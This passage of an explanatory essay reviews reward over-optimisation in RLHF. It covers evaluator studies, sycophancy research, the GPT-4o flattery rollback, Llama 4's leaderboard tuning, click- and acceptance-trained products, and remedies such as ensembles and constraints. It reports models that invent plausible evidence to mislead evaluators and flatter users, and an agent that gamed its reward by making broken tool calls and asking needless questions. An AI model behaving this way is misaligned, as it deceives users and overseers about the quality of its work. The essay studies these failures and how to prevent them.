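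Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions for answers written both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540 before). The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result either.

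The trained models made their mistakes harder to spot. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, including made-up statistics, was more plausible. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's failed the first one.

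When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the model from this experiment. Tests on deliberately planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method detects faults that arise by accident.

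The reading results are stronger evidence about RLHF than the programming results. The programming reward was a fixed check, so that part of the experiment was closer to RLVR with too few tests. It also had only 10 evaluators, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The time limit also restricts what can be concluded from the experiment. Most people take around a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes could only search for relevant parts. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which shows that people can judge these questions well if they have long enough. The experiment is therefore evidence about hurried checking, which is how many people use chatbots, but it does not show that careful experts would be fooled. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators'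 skill or the size of the models.

### The appeal of agreement

People may also prefer a worse answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) checked whether people favoured sycophantic answers in comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of answers with 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how well each predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors when other features were equal, though people also favoured truthful answers.

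Later work suggests that the bias is fairly small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of comparisons, including Anthropic's and one from Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. Counting all agreement as sycophancy will therefore exaggerate the problem.

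In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how people react to flattering advice. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

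Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the two experiments for which the researchers give percentages, participants also trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which participants also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased.

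After discussing their own conflicts, participants with the flattering chatbot also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the other group did, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in an imagined conflict, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75 per cent after critical advice. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

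For the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore did not compare flattery with balanced advice, and some participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. The researchers explain that they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. The study also had no independent verdict on the real conflicts, so some participants who became more confident may have been right.

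The experiments also differed from RLHF in that each participant rated one kind of reply, whereas a labeller sees two answers side by side. Flattery may be easier to recognise next to an honest criticism. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, so the experiments show only that the ratings would reward flattery if a developer used them for training.

Participants were English speakers in the United States who earned between $2.50 and $4 for sessions of 12 to 20 minutes. They reported whether they would use the chatbot again, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

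### When training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the data need not make a trained model sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing. Under the best KL-penalised policy, that probability changes by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

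Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose the reference model agrees 30 per cent of the time and agreeing answers all score half a point more than corrections. The policy then agrees 54 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5 and 98 per cent at λ = 0.1. A half-point reward gap means that labellers prefer the agreeing answer only 62 per cent of the time.

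Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when the reference model is confident of the truth, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This protection is weaker under strong optimisation. If the reference model agrees only 1 per cent of the time, the same half-point gap raises that rate to 3 per cent at λ = 0.5, but to 60 per cent at λ = 0.1.

Weak optimisation favours agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is different from winning most comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer agreement to nine out of ten corrections by 55 to 45 per cent, but choose the tenth, an excellent correction, 95 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so corrections score higher on average. A few very clear and persuasive corrections in the training data could therefore do a lot to prevent sycophancy.

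The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them all. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the answers that agreed with the user scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

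These scores predicted the effect of optimisation. As n increased in best-of-n, the model agreed with users more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised starting point. However, the answers used to measure the reward gap were written to instructions, and a model may answer differently without them. The prompts also had clear factual answers, so the 30 to 40 per cent figure may not apply to personal advice.

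Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt, but they did not test this. Contrary to this suggestion, the gap in quality ratings in the advice experiments was smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, but the two kinds of experiment differed in other ways, so the result does not settle the question. The question matters because a company can collect ratings from its users cheaply, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after complaints that it flattered people.

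### Disagreement between judges

In the summarisation study, labellers agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly the same rate as InstructGPT's labellers. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

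A reward model that learned this split exactly would score the first summary 0.29 points higher. If the reference model were equally likely to write either summary, the best policy at the study's own KL coefficient, 0.05, would write the first 99.7 per cent of the time. The three of seven labellers who preferred the second would almost never get it. Training on demonstrations tends to preserve a mixture of styles, because the model learns to give each some probability.

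The majority preference also depends on who the labellers are. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey for the summarisation study, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino, and none was 60 or older. A different group of labellers might have reversed a split as close as four to three.

Some disagreement is error that better procedures can reduce. The researchers in the summarisation study agreed with each other on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent after discussing them. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. OpenAI still usually collected only one judgement per comparison, so as to cover as many comparisons as possible.

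Guidelines help in a similar way. The instructions for labellers ranked the qualities of a good summary and put capturing the essence of the post above accuracy. This ranking could have decided the wedding example in favour of the first summary, but only by applying OpenAI's priorities to everyone. That may be acceptable for a summary, but Stiennon and colleagues argue that when people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' judgements are not a suitable standard, and developers should hire labellers from the groups the model will affect.

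Expert judges are most useful where other judges make mistakes. A programmer with enough time would probably have caught many of the faulty programs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted as correct. But expertise in a subject does not determine how frank a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, or which side it should take in a family quarrel.

Developers could instead train several reward models, one for each group of judges, which would at least keep a record of minority preferences. They would still need a rule for combining the models' scores. Averaging them brings back much of the original problem, while maximising the lowest score protects minorities but can give a small group a veto. Another option is to use a different reward model for each kind of user, so that nobody has to accept the majority's taste. This would suit differences in style, but a reward model trained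 on people who share a false belief could learn to reward that belief.

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect and use such feedback without bias, especially on highly subjective questions. Better procedures can reduce errors in human judgements, but developers still have to decide whose preferences the reward should represent.

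## What released products have shown

Developers can learn preferences from their own customers as well as from hired labellers. Customers ask about things that matter to them and react to the answers during ordinary use, so their behaviour is a more realistic test of a reward than a laboratory task. But companies rarely disclose the exact rewards they train on, or run comparisons that would isolate the effect of a single change.

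### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

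The April update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI trains its chat models with a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

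An added reward can change a model's behaviour considerably, because it reduces the influence of the existing rewards. Suppose the existing rewards together score a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.06 points. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.08. With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, and a reference model equally likely to give either answer, the best policy would give the frank answer 95 per cent of the time at the lower weight and 2 per cent of the time at the higher one. The scores and weights are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show how a moderate change in the weights could reverse a model's behaviour.

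None of OpenAI's tests before the release measured sycophancy. The model generally did well on the company's standard sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about the change in tone and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

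The live trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. In such trials, OpenAI usually measures thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. Because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, better ratings showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers had improved.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests measured, but its explanation of the flattery is tentative. Its "early assessment" is that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It also believes user feedback likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it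 generally did so.

The direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. The common account that thumbs ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic is therefore plausible but goes further than the company did. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less guarded and said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of the April reward was new.

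Laboratory studies make OpenAI's explanation more credible, because they found that people rate flattering advice highly and that training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. The incident also resembles the experiments in which human approval rose without the answers improving. The incident is weaker evidence about how far developers can optimise a given reward, because OpenAI changed the reward itself and did not publish measurements from different stages of training that could show quality rising and then falling. OpenAI also did not say what share of users disliked the new version.

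OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when live trials look good. It also said it would take expert testers' impressions more seriously and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on user feedback. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help when people come to regret following an answer, but may not when they never find out that the advice was bad. It could even reward flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering model.

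Later reporting suggests that user preferences had also made GPT-4o popular. ziyunli's web post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal article based partly on accounts from people involved in the training. They said that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of these choices. OpenAI internally called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If this account is right, learning from users made the model more appealing but not much more capable, and the same kind of data could make a model either popular or sycophantic.

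### Llama 4 and the public vote

A company can also tune a model to win votes from the general public. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard that LMArena compiles from votes on Chatbot Arena. The score put Maverick second, but it belonged to what the announcement called an "experimental chat version", not the released model. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

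LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the chat version, whose answers were consistently longer than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena's style control setting adjusts scores statistically for features such as length and formatting. With this adjustment, the chat version fell from second to fifth, so presentation explains some of its success. The rest could reflect better content, or features that voters liked and the adjustment missed, such as a friendly tone.

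The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference between the two versions. LMArena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a 400-point lead gives a model ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. A model with a 20-point lead would therefore win only about 53 per cent of comparisons. The Decoder notes that many models have nearly equal scores, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

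Selection can raise a leaderboard score without any tuning. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that LMArena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors too high, for the same reason that best-of-n favours answers that the reward model happens to score too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the winner would gain about 20 points by chance. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers disclose this and say that Cohere's experience with the leaderboard prompted the study.

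Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from the site. Raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A company that receives many votes therefore has an advantage in winning more. The improvement may be real for people who ask similar questions, but a higher score on such prompts does not by itself show that a model has improved at other tasks.

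A Meta spokesperson described the chat version to TechCrunch, in a statement that AINews quotes, as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, rejected a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to online services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

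LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it tightened its rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama (both reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*), so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

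The voters may have been right to prefer the chat version, but anyone who took its rank as evidence about the released model was misled. In its announcement, Meta gave no other test results for the chat version and did not explain how it was trained, so there is no way to tell whether tuning for votes made it less accurate, or whether the tuning used RLHF. The episode is good evidence that developers can substantially raise a public preference score through style, but it does little to show that doing so damages a model.

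### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta's advertising business provides a much better controlled case. Its Text Generation tool suggests other wordings for an advertisement that a business has written, and the business can run up to five versions at once. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a language model for this tool on records of what people clicked.

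Many businesses had already tested several wordings of the same advertisement with the same picture, title and target audience. For each pair of wordings, Meta treated the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the preferred answer. Meta then trained a reward model on these comparisons in the usual way, without needing any labellers. It also tried a reward model that predicted click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

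Jiang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using PPO and a KL penalty. The policy tended to write advertisements that were too long, so they added a length penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback and place it between RLHF and RLVR. The policy still learns from a model of human choices, so in principle it can exploit that model's errors, as any RLHF policy can.

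For ten weeks from 16 February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either the new model, AdLlama, or a version trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher, or about 33 clicks per thousand views compared with 31. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

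This is unusually direct evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a commercial language model, because the comparison model started from the same point and also went through supervised fine-tuning. The gain is much larger than in Meta's bidding system, although the trials measured different things.

The extra clicks may not all come from AdLlama writing more persuasive text. Advertisers who had it created 18.5 per cent more versions of their advertisements, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. With more versions to choose from, that system could raise clicks even if the average text were no better. Advertisers presumably made more versions because they liked AdLlama's suggestions, so the training would still have caused these clicks, though not by making the text more persuasive.

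Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use click-through rate as a proxy because purchases are too infrequent to give a clear training signal. The trial also measured clicks, so it shows that the reward model predicted clicks well enough to be useful, but not whether sales increased. An advertisement that hints at a bigger discount than the shop offers could attract more clicks and fewer buyers. The researchers describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that holds only if the additional clicks are worth about as much as the others.

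Clicks also provide little information about the people who scroll past, who account for about 97 per cent of views. Someone who finds an advertisement irritating and someone who finds it merely irrelevant are both recorded as not clicking. Jiang and colleagues mention other omissions, including creativity, the variety of advertisements across Facebook, and whether a text keeps the tone that the advertiser asked for.

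### Code suggestions trained on acceptance

The code editor Cursor takes its reward directly from users, without a reward model. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

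0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether further suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, so it can release a new version of the policy, collect responses and be ready for the next update within two hours. The feedback is therefore always about the current policy's suggestions. This avoids the problem in the Pong experiment, where human feedback stopped too early.

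The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which programmers may value highly but which is not the same as better code suggestions. Cursor did not publish margins of error or explain how it compared the two versions.

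Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub originally optimised its competing product, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so the company also began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept.

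Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that live trials increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. They also describe two cases of reward hacking, which companies seldom do for a product in use:

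- Composer has to call software tools, for example to read a file. Cursor discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, so a broken call could never lead to a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and asking a question carried no such risk. Composer began to ask for clarification instead of making difficult edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

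Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. This is reasonable for programming, where bad code often fails when someone runs it, but less convincing for personal advice, since users' ratings may have encouraged GPT-4o's flattery. Even at Cursor, the company found the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Users might well have thought each question sensible, because the fault was visible only in the overall rate.

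### Which failures come to light

A faulty reward is easiest to find when it produces odd output. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so its answers mentioned them about 80 times as often as other answers did.

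The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only within it. A habit can spread this way when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees who tested that model immediately noticed its references to goblins.

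The goblin reward was unrelated to users' ratings and did little harm. OpenAI could measure the problem by searching for a word, which would not work for sycophancy or overconfidence. The GPT-4o update attracted attention because the flattery was extreme and appeared within days. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly more agreeable, it would have passed the same tests and drawn few complaints, and OpenAI would have had little reason to investigate.

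## Tests of remedies for reward over-optimisation

OpenAI and Cursor changed their rewards after noticing that a model had learned to exploit them. Researchers have also tested ways to prevent or delay over-optimisation during training. Their remedies limit the optimiser, treat the reward model's scores as uncertain, update the reward model as the policy changes, or replace it with another source of reward.

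A remedy can raise the highest true reward that training reaches, or it can delay the decline that follows. Many tests report only the true reward after a fixed amount of training, which does not separate the two effects. For example, true reward might peak at 1.2 under ordinary training and then fall to 0.6, while with a remedy it rises to 1.1 and stays there. The final true reward is 83 per cent higher with the remedy, but stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model.

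### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Developers measure true reward at intervals and keep the last version before that reward starts to fall. The version they keep can only be as good as the peak in true reward, which may be low if the reward model is weak.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and its scores counted as the true reward. The proxy reward came from the same small model as the policy, prompted to grade the work.

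Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the proxy, checking the expert's scores every 50 to 100 steps and stopping at the first decline, achieved 8 per cent of that gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans. The step at which the expert's scores began to fall also varied between runs that differed only in random seed, so a developer cannot find it once and reuse it. The researchers also could not easily undo over-optimisation.

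Even when the policy was trained on the expert's scores, its answers eventually lost their variety, and Ye and Benton manually stopped those runs early.

A KL penalty needs no repeated checks, but in Gao and colleagues' simulation it worked much like stopping early. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) limit the proxy reward itself in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two scores as the reward. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. For the true reward, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

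The researchers first maximised each score separately and called the value at which true reward began to fall the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to both scores together and found that the best combination differed from the two separate proxy points, because the scores were correlated. A developer who combines several rewards therefore cannot set a safe limit for each one separately.

Training then adjusts the weight of each score to keep it at its limit:

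weight ← weight + step size × (target − current score)

If the target is 0.48, the weight rises when the policy reaches only 0.46 and falls when it reaches 0.50. In one version the weight can become negative, so that training pushes the score back down. The main objective is to stay close to the reference model, so the policy moves away from it only as far as the targets require.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints prevented over-optimisation and improved the true reward. They also developed a version that searches for the proxy points during a single training run, which saves computing. Both versions must still use the true reward to find those points, so a company would need human judgements. A constraint can hold a policy near the best point its scores allow, but it does not correct the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*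 (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model, since the original test used fixed formulas and a small classifier.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models give the same answer different scores, at least one of them must be wrong. An ensemble of reward models uses these differences as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. Suppose four of five reward models give answer A a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give answer B 1.8. A has the higher average, 2.0, because of one outlier. Taking the lowest score instead favours B by 1.8 to 1. Another pessimistic rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. A's scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting half the variance reduces A's average to 0 and leaves B's at 1.8.

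*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a simulation like Gao and colleagues'. A 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold model and labelled the comparisons. The researchers trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

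The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 answers. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under either pessimistic rule, but it did under simple averaging when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final score.

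A few months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest models for summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

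That variety made ensembles useful. In best-of-n, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90 per cent with one whose members had been pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and Coste and colleagues did not use it for their ensembles.

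Training with reinforcement learning nevertheless exposed errors that all the members shared:

- About 8 per cent of the answers in the assistant's preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

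The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, but some over-optimisation remained under PPO. Much of the remaining difference comes from which errors each study could detect. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. If the gold model and the small models all overvalued lists, a policy that wrote more lists would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and counted the lists directly. They also found that less reward hacking was apparent when the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble than when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the data.

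The noise probably also differed from human labelling errors. Labels reversed at random do not consistently favour any feature, so reward models trained on them tend to make scattered errors that an ensemble can average out, whereas hurried people who all prefer answers that look well organised make the same error repeatedly.

Averaging reward models does not remove the error they share. In the simple model of quality plus noise, suppose quality has a variance of 1 and each reward model's error also has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models. With a single reward model, 50 per cent of any proxy gain is real. Averaging five reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, so 62.5 per cent is real. Even an unlimited number of reward models would raise this only to 67 per cent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows,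 the best policy for it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

### Hedging against errors in a single reward model

Running several reward models takes extra memory and computing, so other methods estimate how far to trust a single model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) focus on the sign of the advantage, which shows whether an answer scored above or below its group's average, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An error in the score does the most damage when it puts a bad answer above the average, because GRPO then makes that answer more likely.

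A reward model usually converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and then adds them up with learned weights. Ono and colleagues calculate how much those weights would have to change to reverse an advantage's sign:

robustness = size of advantage / distance of the answer's features from the group average

They then multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/robustness, where ε is the possible error in the weights. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.2. One is fairly typical, at a distance of 1, so its robustness is 0.2 and training halves its advantage. The other is unusual, at a distance of 4, so its robustness is 0.05. Its multiplier is therefore −1, and training makes the answer less likely instead of more. An unusual answer needs a larger advantage before training will reinforce it.

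The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model rated above a reference answer. The ordinary method is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The behaviour-supported method, from the 2025 paper of that name, discourages answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary method | Ensemble with variance penalty | Behaviour-supported | Sign robustness |
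|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

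Sign robustness performed best in five of the six settings, but its advantage varied widely. It nearly tripled the win rate of the smallest policy and made almost no difference to the 3-billion-parameter model on summaries. The advantage also shrank when the reward model was trained on more comparisons. On general instructions, the ordinary method made both policies worse, while sign robustness improved them, though the larger one only slightly.

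These scores were measured at the end of training, so some of the benefit comes from avoiding a decline. For the smallest policy, Ono and colleagues also compared sign robustness with perfectly timed early stopping of the ordinary method. The ordinary method's gold score peaked at a drift of about 100 nats, but that peak was still below the final score for sign robustness. Sign robustness still needed a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods.

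The ensemble did worse than the ordinary method on all four summary tests. Ono and colleagues used three small reward models in place of a larger one to keep the total size comparable, but using bigger reward models did not improve the result for Pythia 1B. Some of the ensemble's results come from a single run.

Another approach assumes that the scores may be wrong by up to a certain total amount and prepares for the worst case. The usual version maximises the lowest average reward a policy could receive under that assumption. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this is too cautious. It instead minimises regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same corrected scores.

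Suppose answers A, B and C score 1, 0.4 and 0, and the scores may be wrong by 1 point in total. Ordinary optimisation always gives A. A policy's average does worst if its most common answer is overrated, so the cautious version gives A and B 50 per cent of the time each. Minimising regret gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. If B is really worth 1.4, this policy falls short of the best by 0.32 points, compared with 0.4 for always giving A. If A is really worth 2, it again falls short by 0.32, compared with 0.8 for the even split.

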